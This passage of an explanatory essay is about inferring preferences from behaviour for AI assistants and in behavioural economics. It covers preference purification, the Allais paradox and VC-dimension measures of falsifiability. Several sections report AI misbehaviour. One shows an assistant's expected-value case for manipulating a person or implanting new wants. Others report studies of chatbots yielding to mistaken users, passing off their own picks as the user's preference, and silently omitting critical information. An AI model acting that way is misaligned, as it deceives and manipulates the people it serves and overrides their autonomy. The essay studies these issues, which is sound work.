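The earlier theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the robot's beliefs are correct given the evidence it has seen. More orders would not help a robot with a sign error, because it never considers that its formula might be wrong.

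A broken model can also pass an early test of whether it predicts the person's orders. Carey describes a robot that treats two different actions as one. Suppose the assistant's software lists cake with nuts and cake without nuts as the same item. Ana always orders cake without nuts, so the assistant predicts "cake" correctly every time, but when it starts choosing for her, it sends cake with nuts.

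Carey designed these examples to show what is possible, and they don't show how often such errors occur. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also relies less on inference about the user. It gives the machine a small set of additional goals and proves that these are enough to make it accept correction in a version of the off-switch game where the players may not see everything.

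### Making people more rational

An assistant with a sound model may still have a reason to take over. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can change how a person behaves, through anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. Suppose an advert makes Ana buy crackers every day. She may still be rational and now want crackers, or she may want what she always wanted, and the advert has taken over her planner. Both accounts fit everything she does before and after the advert.

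Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding in terms of regret. An agent overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour earns far less reward than it could. The advert overrides Ana's preferences on the second account but not the first, so we can use the definition to identify manipulation only after determining what she wants by some other means.

The definition also has no neutral starting point. Someone who already chooses badly will have high regret even if the system leaves them alone, so the definition counts failing to make them perfectly rational as overriding them too.

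The assistant that allowed for temptation settled on an 83% belief that Ana prefers salad. Suppose her preferred dish is worth 2 points and the other is worth 1. If she prefers salad but eats cake on 80% of evenings, she averages 1.2 points, and the assistant could raise this to 2 by making her choose salad every time. If she prefers cake, the same change would lower her average from 1.8 to 1. The expected gain is 0.83 × 0.8 − 0.17 × 0.8, or about 0.53 points an evening. Since her dinners can't lower the 83%, the assistant will favour making her choose salad no matter what she eats.

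An assistant may even gain by giving people new wants. Suppose Ana is perfectly rational and her life is worth 100 points by her present wants. The assistant could make her crave something easy to supply, after which her life would be worth 200 points by the new want and 99.5 by the old ones. If the assistant assigns even a 1% probability to the new want being genuinely hers, the expected value of her life after the change is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 99.5, or about 100.5 points, which is more than the original 100.

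Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the case for disobedience, because the robot that best serves an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They acknowledge that their formalism leaves out mental integrity and self-determination. A designer could add the value of deciding for oneself to the reward function, but the assistant would face the original problem again if it had to infer from Ana's behaviour how much she cares about it.

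### Platforms that obey every click

Many online platforms make the opposite error and treat whatever people click on as what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such platforms to a host refilling a bowl of chips. They model a user as having an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q. With probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, the item hooks the impulsive self, and the user continues to the next one even if the considered self has lost interest.

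While interest lasts, each item is worth v to the considered self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. On average,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The second term in each line covers items people keep consuming after they would rather have stopped. The table sets v to 1.5 and W to 1.

| Content | Items before interest ends | p | Session length | Value to the user |
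|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 10 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 10 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that saw only session lengths could not distinguish the second row from the third. If it could vary only the moreishness and tried to maximise session length, it would end up at the last row, where the user gets nothing from visiting. If the content were slightly more moreish, the considered self would stop visiting altogether, so the platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse as users went "cold turkey". Moreish content may also be more valuable, in which case a moderate amount makes users better off.

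Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones, a normative assumption that a user who enjoys mindless scrolling might reject.

Surveys give some evidence about how far people's clicks diverge from their considered preferences. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. They asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

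People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). So clicks were a misleading guide to what people said they wanted from political content, but the overall ratings give little evidence that the whole feed exploited compulsive behaviour.

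Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by these answers, giving stated preferences priority over clicks. The new feed was less angry and partisan, mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may regret some of their clicks and still, on reflection, want a one-sided feed. The re-ranking had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more material might get a different result.

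### Chatbots that trust users too much or too little

Chatbots have no explicit reliability score for each user, but researchers can test what chatbots assume about people. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how models from 2024 predicted people's choices in nearly 10,000 problems involving gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choice that paid more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to the humans' actual choices.

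Liu and colleagues also showed the models which sweets someone had picked from several sets, and asked how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both GPT-4o and people largely treated the choices as rational. A chatbot with this assumption would treat Ana's cakes as evidence of what she prefers and miss any temptation. Newer models may differ, and choices between gambles are a narrow test.

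Chatbots can also trust their users too much. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, describe how chatbots often give way to users who are wrong. They also tried making chatbots revise their answers only in response to evidence. This mainly changed how readily the chatbots gave way, and it made only one model better at telling valid corrections from manipulation. Lowering a system's trust in its users can therefore make it give way less often to users who are wrong but reject more valid corrections.

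Other evidence shows chatbots deciding too much for users. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), leading models often miss when a user's stated preferences don't settle a choice, and may present their own pick as what the user wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes chatbots that told people what they "should" do about spending, dating and careers. Users had often asked for these verdicts and accepted them. Their agreement is weak evidence that the advice suited them, because they had adopted the chatbot's standards along the way.

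In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) ran the closest test of how a belief about the user's abilities changes an answer. Cahyono gave five chatbots 100 everyday questions and varied only what they remembered about the user. A note that the user was anxious and "not good with numbers" contained no request, but in three of the five models it raised the share of answers that left out critical information by 7 to 12 percentage points, compared with irrelevant notes.

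A remembered preference for short answers had a larger effect on some models. It raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers with a critical omission from 16% to 64%. On questions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy, the model picked an option without explaining the trade-off 38% of the time, but almost never did so without the remembered preference. Most answers with a critical omission gave no sign that anything was missing. Users can't object to a decision they don't know about, so the chatbot never receives the evidence that might correct its belief.

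*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) points out that a chatbot neglects a duty of care if it complies uncritically with a vulnerable user's wishes, but undermines the user's autonomy if it overrides them. It argues that designers have paid too little attention to the options in between.

One option is to tell people what they need to know and let them decide. Cahyono had chatbots list the essential points before reading their notes about the user, then adapt the answer. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing information than telling them not to leave out anything important. It also made chatbots less likely to choose for the user. When the notes described an anxious user who liked short answers and the user asked for a simple reply, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose for the user 15% of the time, down from 60%.

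## On what grounds do economists call a choice a mistake?

Economists usually call a choice a mistake when it conflicts with the person's other choices and only something irrelevant seems to explain the difference. But the conflict doesn't show which choice was wrong. To settle that, economists have to work out what the person would have chosen without error, and critics doubt there is always an answer.

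Welfare economists traditionally needed no theory of error, because they assumed that people choose consistently and counted them as better off when they got what they chose. Experiments then undermined the assumption of consistency. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. Both groups faced the same choice, since every student would go home with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Having owned a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the figures don't show whether the sellers valued it too much or the choosers too little.

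### Reconstructing the choice without the error

Many behavioural economists respond to inconsistent choices with preference purification. They treat these choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have shown if they had reasoned without error.

The best-known example is a cafeteria described by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler. They argue for "nudges", changes in presentation that steer people without restricting their options. Suppose Ana eats at the cafeteria and takes cake or salad, whichever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something at the front, so either choice will influence her. Sunstein and Thaler recommend the display that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". They mean the judgement customers would make if they paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

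Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a statistical version in 2001. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about medical risks are inconsistent. The doctor fits a model that allows the patient to misweight probabilities and to care more about losses than gains. The doctor then resets those two features to the values that expected utility theory requires, and picks the treatment that the corrected model favours. Expected utility theory tells people to weight the value of each outcome by its actual probability. The economists use it as the standard because they consider it the right one, not because of anything in the patient's answers.

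A well-known puzzle, the Allais paradox, shows how little the standard settles. In one situation, people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, they choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain sum in the first and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. If u is the value of a prize and winning nothing is worth 0, expected utility theory recommends the certain sum only if

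u($500,000) > 0.1 × u($2.5 million) + 0.89 × u($500,000)

Subtracting the last term from both sides gives 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.1 × u($2.5 million), which is the condition for preferring the 11% chance in the second situation. So the two popular choices are inconsistent, but the theory gives no reason to change one rather than the other. The statistician Leonard Savage made both choices and decided on reflection that the second was his error, but someone else could keep the second and change the first.

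### An inner agent who never errs

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent has coherent preferences, and the shell distorts them through inattention, miscalculation and weak will. In the terms used for Ana's assistant, the inner agent supplies the reward function and the shell is the error-prone part of the planner. Economists don't literally believe in this agent, but Infante and colleagues think purification makes sense only if people are built as though they had one.

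Their main objection is that no psychological theory shows that error-free reasoning would lead to a single preference in every context. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe, an ordinary customer, but with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not settle which is better for him, all things considered. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, as Joe does.

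If SuperReasoner decided to be consistent and always take the fruit, he would be creating a preference arbitrarily, and his decision would not show what Joe had wanted all along.

Infante and colleagues also point out that psychologists can explain Joe's choices without mentioning error. Joe pays more attention to the dish at the front, so its attractions influence him more. This explains the cake on one day and the fruit on another equally well. Calling one of them a mistake adds nothing to the explanation or the predictions, so Joe's choices cannot show that the label is wrong.

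Some economists might identify the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking, which psychologists often call System 2. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved after fast, automatic thinking and mainly supports it, so we have no reason to assume that it could produce a full set of coherent preferences by itself. They suggest that economists may be protecting their traditional theory from contrary evidence by applying it to imaginary agents instead of real people.

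They do not object to a more modest use of the same calculations. An economist who maps unemployment may have to assign a single address to someone with two homes, without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives. A doctor could likewise reconcile a patient's conflicting answers to reach a decision. Ana's assistant could do this too, but it would have no grounds for calling her cakes mistakes.

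### Can purification do without the inner agent?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who coined the term "preference purification", replied that an observer can sometimes identify a mistake without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets.

In their response, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues describe a Joe who also values small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he notices his waistline in the mirror. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking him which of these moods reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on his mood.

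This is a good reply to anyone who relies on regret expressed in only one setting. It is weaker when a person regrets the cake in every setting, including at the counter with the cake in view. Infante and colleagues chose an example in which the regrets conflict, and it would take experiments to find out how often real people's regrets do.

Hausman also suggested measuring preferences in settings that present the options without bias, but it is hard to know which settings those are. For example, researchers can ask people to choose between two options or to put a price on each. Neither method is obviously biased, but for some pairs people tend to choose one option and put a higher price on the other.

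Another defence is based on whether a person's attitudes are consistent, regardless of how the person reasons. It defines purified preferences as the preferences the person would have if their attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to their real ones. Suppose Ana intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires eating salad, and knows that the choice is hers, but intends to have cake instead. Her attitudes conflict whatever process produced them, so this account does not have to assume an inner agent.

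But the conflict has two simple repairs. Ana could plan to eat salad instead of cake, or she could stop intending to stay healthy. If the second repair would clash with many of her other attitudes, the first is closer to the real Ana. If it wouldn't, a defender can break the tie with outside evidence, such as the fact that health is generally good for people. That may well be sensible, but the verdict would then depend on a view about what is good for people in general, and not only on what Ana wants.

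The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that economists who want to respect people's own judgement face a dilemma. If purified preferences are real states of mind, every inconsistent choice is a case of weak will, which is hard to believe of people who make the popular choices in the Allais paradox. If purified preferences are only what people would want under ideal conditions, they may not be a guide to what those people want now. For instance, someone who knew everything might no longer want to read, but we can't infer from this how much an ignorant person wants books.

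Thoma's solution is to start from what people want for its own sake and count only their errors about how to get it as mistakes. If Ana wants to avoid sugar and chooses the cake because she misread the label, she has made a mistake by her own standards, but if she knows what is in it and gives more weight to pleasure that day, she may not have.

People's basic desires may still be too vague to settle a choice. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, gives the example of three flats at the same price:

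| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Someone who prefers whichever flat has more advantages will prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. These preferences are circular, which violates expected utility theory. Reversing any one of them would break the circle, but neither the theory nor the person's desires necessarily determine which one to reverse. Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that rational people must have precise preferences, but it doesn't follow that an economist can find a precise preference in someone who hasn't yet formed one.

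*Permissible preference purification* (2023) is more moderate, accepting that even true preferences may sometimes depend on context. It argues that economists should find out why each choice depends on context before correcting it. Ana might take the cake at the front because she didn't see the salad, in which case pointing it out would help her. Or she might see both dishes, have no settled preference, and take whichever is at the front. Her choices at the counter would be the same in either case, so they can't show which explanation is right.

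### Four principles that cannot all hold

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, present the difficulty as an impossibility result. By "context" they mean anything that influences a choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to how good the options are. The result concerns four axioms, which Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) set out formally in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*:

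- Normative individualism: one option can be better for a person than another only if they would choose it over the other in at least one context. If they would choose it in every context, it must be better.
- Choice context-independence: the person makes the same choices in every context.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for the person is the same in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: in each context, whatever the person chooses is better for them in that context.

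If the first two axioms hold, the third and fourth follow, and economists can read a person's welfare directly from their choices. But the second is a claim about behaviour, and experiments have shown that it is often false. When it is false, the third and fourth contradict each other, as Ana's case shows. She takes whichever dish is at the front, cake or salad. In each context, either dish could be better for her, so there are four possibilities.

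| Better when cake is at the front | Better when salad is at the front | Normative individualism | Normative context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Cake | Allows | Allows | Excludes |
| Salad | Salad | Allows | Allows | Excludes |
| Cake | Salad | Allows | Excludes | Allows |
| Salad | Cake | Allows | Excludes | Excludes |

Purification requires normative context-independence, which leaves two answers, and the axioms don't determine which to pick. Consumer sovereignty gives a single answer but can be hard to accept. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the description of one programme said it would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. When the description said that 400 people would die, only 22% of another group did. Under consumer sovereignty, anyone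 whose choice would change with the wording would be right both times.

In their impossibility result, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent choices might be impossible. An economist who adds an assumption about which context to trust can still infer them. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors. But normative individualism is already a substantial assumption. If Ana took salad in every context, it would rule out the claim that she is better off with cake, whereas under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem her behaviour alone would rule out no preference.

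The axioms also depend on the economist's view of what is relevant. A voter may support a candidate who manipulates social media. The economist may think the manipulation should count against the candidate, while the voter considers it a normal part of campaigning.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2025), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, propose consumer autonomy, a weaker principle than consumer sovereignty. Under this principle, economists should defer to a choice only if the person knows about the irrelevant influences on it. If Ana doesn't realise that the display affects her, the economist should tell her about it instead of guessing what she would otherwise choose. But knowing about an influence isn't enough, because people with an addiction may understand exactly what is influencing them and still wish it didn't.

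### Ranking only what the choices agree on

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a framework in which one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice between them changes with the context, the economist leaves the two unranked.

Suppose a student values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. She would take the mug over $3 and take $8 over the mug in both situations. At $5, she would take the money when choosing but keep the mug when selling. The mug is therefore better for her than $3 and worse than $8, but the framework doesn't rank it against $5.

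These rankings are easy to refute. If Ana takes cake even once when salad is available, salad isn't better for her by this rule. But before applying the rule, the economist removes any choices that count as mistakes, which can include the contrary evidence. Suppose again that Ana always eats cake after work and salad on days off. Neither dish ranks above the other until the economist removes the choices she made while tired, and then salad ranks higher.

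Bernheim and Rangel originally suggested treating a choice as suspect if the circumstances impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a plan. Tiredness might qualify. Hunger is harder to judge. In Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, more workers picked an unhealthy snack for the following week if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. An economist could discard the late-afternoon choices on the grounds that hunger distorted them, or could discard the after-lunch choices on the grounds that people who have just eaten are bad at imagining hunger.

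Bernheim proposed a stricter test in 2016. An economist may discard a choice only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information they had, and would have chosen differently had they understood. The test allows the economist to discard the choice of a visitor to London who looks the wrong way before stepping into the road. It doesn't allow this for Ana's choice of cake if she knows what cake is and what it does to her. An assistant that followed the test therefore could not dismiss her cakes as temptation, and would have to leave cake and salad unranked. Even this test relies on a claim about what the person would have chosen had they understood, which the original choice cannot confirm.

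Infante and colleagues find the framework unhelpful before the economist discards any choices, because it leaves so many options unranked. Thoma defends it, arguing that when choices conflict, the person's desires often don't determine which option is better, and that economists should then admit there is no answer. Thoma still worries that if economists defer to people who may be wrong about what is good for them, it isn't obvious why they should overrule people who are wrong only about how to get it.

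### Attitudes to risk or errors of arithmetic?

Economists still disagree about whether some of the best-known patterns in their experiments are mistakes. People tend to value a small chance of winning money at more than its average payout, and a large chance at less. The pattern reverses for losses. Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) describes this by weighting small probabilities as if they were larger and large ones as if they were smaller, and it also gives losses more weight than gains. Many economists regard these weights as part of people's preferences about risk.

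Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for the same patterns in tasks without risk. Participants put a value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and ten were empty. The lottery version paid the contents of one box chosen at random, while the "mirror" version paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever the person thinks of risk.

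In the main version, 184 people did 12 tasks with lotteries and the same 12 with mirrors. Including a first run and several variations, the study had 673 participants. People misvalued the mirrors in the same pattern as the lotteries, and about as strongly. Those who showed the pattern more strongly with lotteries also tended to show it more strongly with mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value, and that economists shouldn't treat it as a taste for or against risk when they assess people's welfare.

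Whether a choice counts as a mistake affects what an adviser should do. Suppose a client values a 90% chance of $25 at $19, and someone offers $20 for it. If the $19 reflects a dislike of risk, the client should sell. If the client doesn't mind risk and has miscalculated, selling means giving up $2.50 on average.

In a comment on the experiment, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) blamed its results on a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. The rest mostly valued the mirrors correctly but valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the research blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. In earlier studies, the figure was about 3%.

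Confusion can produce the same pattern that prospect theory describes. Suppose two-thirds of people value every mirror correctly and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. On average, the group then values a $2.50 mirror at $5.83 and a $22.50 mirror at $19.17. It seems to overvalue the small amount and undervalue the large one, although nobody in it has that bias.

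George Wu, one of the critics, ran an experiment with simple choices between two options, where random answers can't produce this pattern. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. The results didn't fit prospect theory perfectly, since only half the participants took the 10% gamble.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, Oprea (2025) answered that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among the participants who made no comprehension errors, the average values of the mirrors still show the pattern. Both findings can be true if most of these people valued the mirrors correctly and a minority made large errors in the same direction. Oprea's *Reply to Data Colada* adds that the original paper offered evidence about what prospect theory describes and did not reject the theory.

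The high rate of incoherent answers in this study is a good reason to doubt that errors were as common in earlier ones. But dropping everyone who failed a comprehension question may also remove the people who find such calculations hardest, and Oprea's explanation is about those people.

Even if the mirror results hold up, they show only that error can produce the pattern when no risk is involved. Someone could misjudge mirrors and also have a real taste for long shots. Oprea could identify errors in the mirrors because he had set the correct answer in advance. No single value of a lottery is correct for everyone, so calling someone's valuation a mistake requires assuming that people go wrong in both tasks for the same reason.

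### When the researcher makes the mistake

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accuses behavioural economists of a "bias bias", a tendency to see biases where there are none. In one of his examples, many people think that a coin is more likely to land heads, heads, tails than three heads in a row. Researchers have called this a fallacy, because in three tosses each sequence has a probability of one in eight. But in four tosses, heads-heads-tails appears somewhere in 4 of the 16 possible sequences, and three heads in a row in only 3. People who are used to watching longer series of tosses may be correctly judging which sequence is more likely to appear somewhere in the series, which is a slightly different question.

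The strongest response is that some choices are mistakes by any standard the person could plausibly hold. In some energy markets, several companies sell the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of such claims, agree that economists can reasonably call this a mistake. Gigerenzer's charge therefore counts against particular accusations of bias, but doesn't show that people rarely make mistakes. The energy case is easy because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so economists can rank the options by price, but they have no comparable way to rank cake and salad for Ana.

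## How can we measure whether a model of a person could fail?

One way is to count how many choices a model can fit no matter what the person chooses. Another is to fit the model to made-up people and measure how badly it fits them. If a model fits nearly everyone, real or made-up, fitting Ana is little evidence for it. Economists have turned both ideas into numerical measures, but the underlying dispute began with psychoanalysis.

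### The patient who says no

Karl Popper complained that psychoanalysts could explain any behaviour. Popper (1957), in *Science*, gives the example of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian could attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation, the redirection of an impulse into something admirable. A follower of Alfred Adler could attribute both to feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, so it would have been wrong if astronomers had seen no shift.

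Freud faced a similar objection from a critic who compared his method to "Heads I win, tails you lose". The critic objected that if a patient accepted the analyst's account of their childhood, this confirmed the account, and if the patient rejected it, the analyst called that resistance and counted it as confirmation too. In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) replied that he took neither answer at face value and looked for indirect signs, such as new memories that extended the account. If the patient showed no reaction and nothing further developed, he concluded that he had made a mistake.

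So Freud did name an outcome that would count against an account. But he also allowed that a patient who didn't react might still do so later, and he thought a patient's "no" was rarely a legitimate disagreement and usually meant resistance or that the account was still incomplete. Ana is in much the same position as Freud's patients when her assistant treats her objections as further signs of temptation.

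The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought that Popper had misidentified the fault in Freudian psychoanalysis. In *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1986), he argues that the evidence from therapy is weak because analysts' expectations can shape what their patients produce, and that a proper test would need studies outside the consulting room. In *Popper's fundamental misdiagnosis of the scientific defects of freudian psychoanalysis* (2009), he adds that Popper concluded the theory was untestable because he could not imagine behaviour that would contradict it. That criticism is fair, because such behaviour may be possible even if no one has imagined it. It is also a good reason to want a measure based on proof or simulation instead.

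Popper knew that people can always rescue a theory by adding an assumption. In *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good rescues from bad ones. He accepts a revised theory only if it predicts some new fact that the old one gave no reason to expect. He calls the revision progressive if observation then confirms some of its new predictions, and degenerating if it only reinterprets the awkward fact.

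Suppose the assistant predicts that Ana will choose salad, sees her take cake, and says she was tempted. That explanation alone accounts for one choice and predicts nothing new. If the assistant adds that tiredness causes the temptation, it predicts that she will take cake more often after long days, which it can check against her calendar. Lakatos's rule is easy to apply to a single excuse like this one, but harder to apply to a model that could excuse any choice from the start. For that kind of model, we need to know how much it rules out.

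### A theorist and a sceptical editor

*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) describes a theorist, Alice, who wants to convince a journal editor, Bob, that her theory of choice is right. She gives someone a questionnaire in which each question offers two options. She chooses the questions but can't tamper with the answers. When she reports that her theory fits every answer, Bob wonders whether it would have fitted every possible set of answers. If so, the theory "shatters" the questionnaire, and the experiment could not have shown it to be wrong.

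The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a theory is the number of questions in the longest questionnaire that the theory shatters. If Alice asks more questions than that, some set of answers would refute her theory, whichever questions she chooses.

Suppose Alice's theory is that Ana has an ideal number of scoops of ice cream, and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. A single question, such as whether she wants two scoops or three, can't refute this theory, because each answer fits some ideal. But two questions can refute it. If Ana takes two scoops over three, her ideal is below 2.5, and if she takes four over one, it is above 2.5, so no ideal fits both answers. Any two questions have some pair of answers that no ideal fits, so the theory's VC dimension, the largest number of questions for which it can fit every combination of answers, is 1.

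Now suppose Alice relaxes her theory so that Ana's liking may fall faster on one side of her ideal than on the other.

| Two scoops or three? | One scoop or four? | Strict theory | Relaxed theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One | Fits | Fits |
| Three | Four | Fits | Fits |
| Two | Four | Refuted | Fits: her ideal is two, and she minds too little more than too much |
| Three | One | Refuted | Fits: her ideal is three, and she minds too much more than too little |

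The relaxed theory shatters this questionnaire. On a longer scale, Alice could keep adding wider pairs around the same midpoint and her theory would still fit every set of answers, so its VC dimension is infinite. Basu and Echenique use the relaxed theory as an example of a theory with finite VC dimension, but they overlook pairs nested inside one another. The slip doesn't affect their main results.

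A theory with infinite VC dimension can still be falsified. Ana would refute even the relaxed theory if she took one scoop over two and four scoops over three, because she would have no single ideal. But Bob no longer gets any guarantee from the length of the questionnaire alone, so he has to look at the questions. This matters for an assistant that chooses which dishes to offer, because it can collect years of dinners that fit its model without ever offering a choice that could have contradicted it.

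### How many questions would convince the editor?

Basu and Echenique's main results concern bets whose payoffs depend on something uncertain, such as tomorrow's weather. Each possibility, such as rain or snow, is a state of the world. They compare three theories:

- Under expected utility, a person gives each state a probability and picks the bet with the higher average payoff.
- Under Choquet expected utility, the weights need not add up, so "rain or snow" can count for more than rain and snow do separately.
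- Under max–min expected utility, a person has several sets of probabilities in mind and judges each bet by the least favourable one.

Economists developed the two looser theories because expected utility can't explain why people often prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. The table gives the VC dimension of each theory.

| Theory | 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 20 |
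| Choquet expected utility | At least 252 | At least 184,756 |
| Max–min expected utility | Infinite | Infinite |

With 10 states, Bob can therefore insist on 11 questions for expected utility, but he would need more than 250 for Choquet expected utility. For max–min expected utility, no number is enough with three or more states, although the theory's VC dimension is 2 when there are only two.

These figures assume that each extra euro is worth the same to a person. If Alice could also adjust how much each one is worth, all three theories would be harder to refute. But she could make max–min testable by limiting how complicated the sets of probabilities may be. Basu and Echenique read their results as showing that flexible theories need such limits before a good fit should impress anyone. They also warn against judging a theory's flexibility by its number of adjustable parameters, since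 some theories with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

A high VC dimension also makes prediction harder. The number of observations an analyst needs for reliable forecasts grows in proportion to the VC dimension, and if the dimension is infinite, no fixed number is enough. An analyst could fit the max–min theory closely to thousands of past choices and still predict new ones badly. The unrestricted planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is an extreme case, since it fits any answers.

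A theory with a VC dimension of 10 may fit 2,047 of the 2,048 possible sets of answers to 11 questions. But by a standard theorem, it can fit at most about 5% of the possible sets of answers to 30 questions. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (Dale, 2022) calls the share of possible answer sets that a hypothesis rules out its "surprise". If the VC dimension is finite, surprise approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, whichever questions the experimenter picks.

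### Counting what a theory can fit

VC dimension suits theories that rule out some answers entirely. The noisy-choice rule allows every answer, so for a model like this it makes more sense to ask how closely its predictions can match how often Ana takes each dish.

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 to measure a theory by the share of all possible data sets that it fits exactly. The smaller this share, or "area", the more impressive it is when the theory fits the observed data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang show in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* how this measure can mislead. Their example can be applied to Ana if the data are two numbers, the share of evenings on which she takes cake after work and the share on her days off. Every possible data set is then a point in a square. The theory that she takes cake more often after work allows half of the points. If the square is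 divided into a fine checkerboard, a theory that allows only the points on black cells also allows half.

Selten's measure gives both theories the same score, although only one of them is a real claim about Ana. The checkerboard excludes almost nothing of interest, because every point it rules out lies right next to one it allows. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure how far a theory misses, not just whether it misses.

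### Fitting a model to made-up people

Their measure is called restrictiveness:

restrictiveness = model's average error on made-up data / baseline's average error on the same data

The baseline is a crude prediction that any sensible model should beat. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the situations, and any background constraints that the made-up data must satisfy.
2. Draw many data sets at random, with every permitted one equally likely.
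3. Adjust the model's parameters to fit each data set as closely as possible, and record the remaining error.
4. Record the baseline's error on the same data sets.
5. Divide the model's average error by the baseline's.

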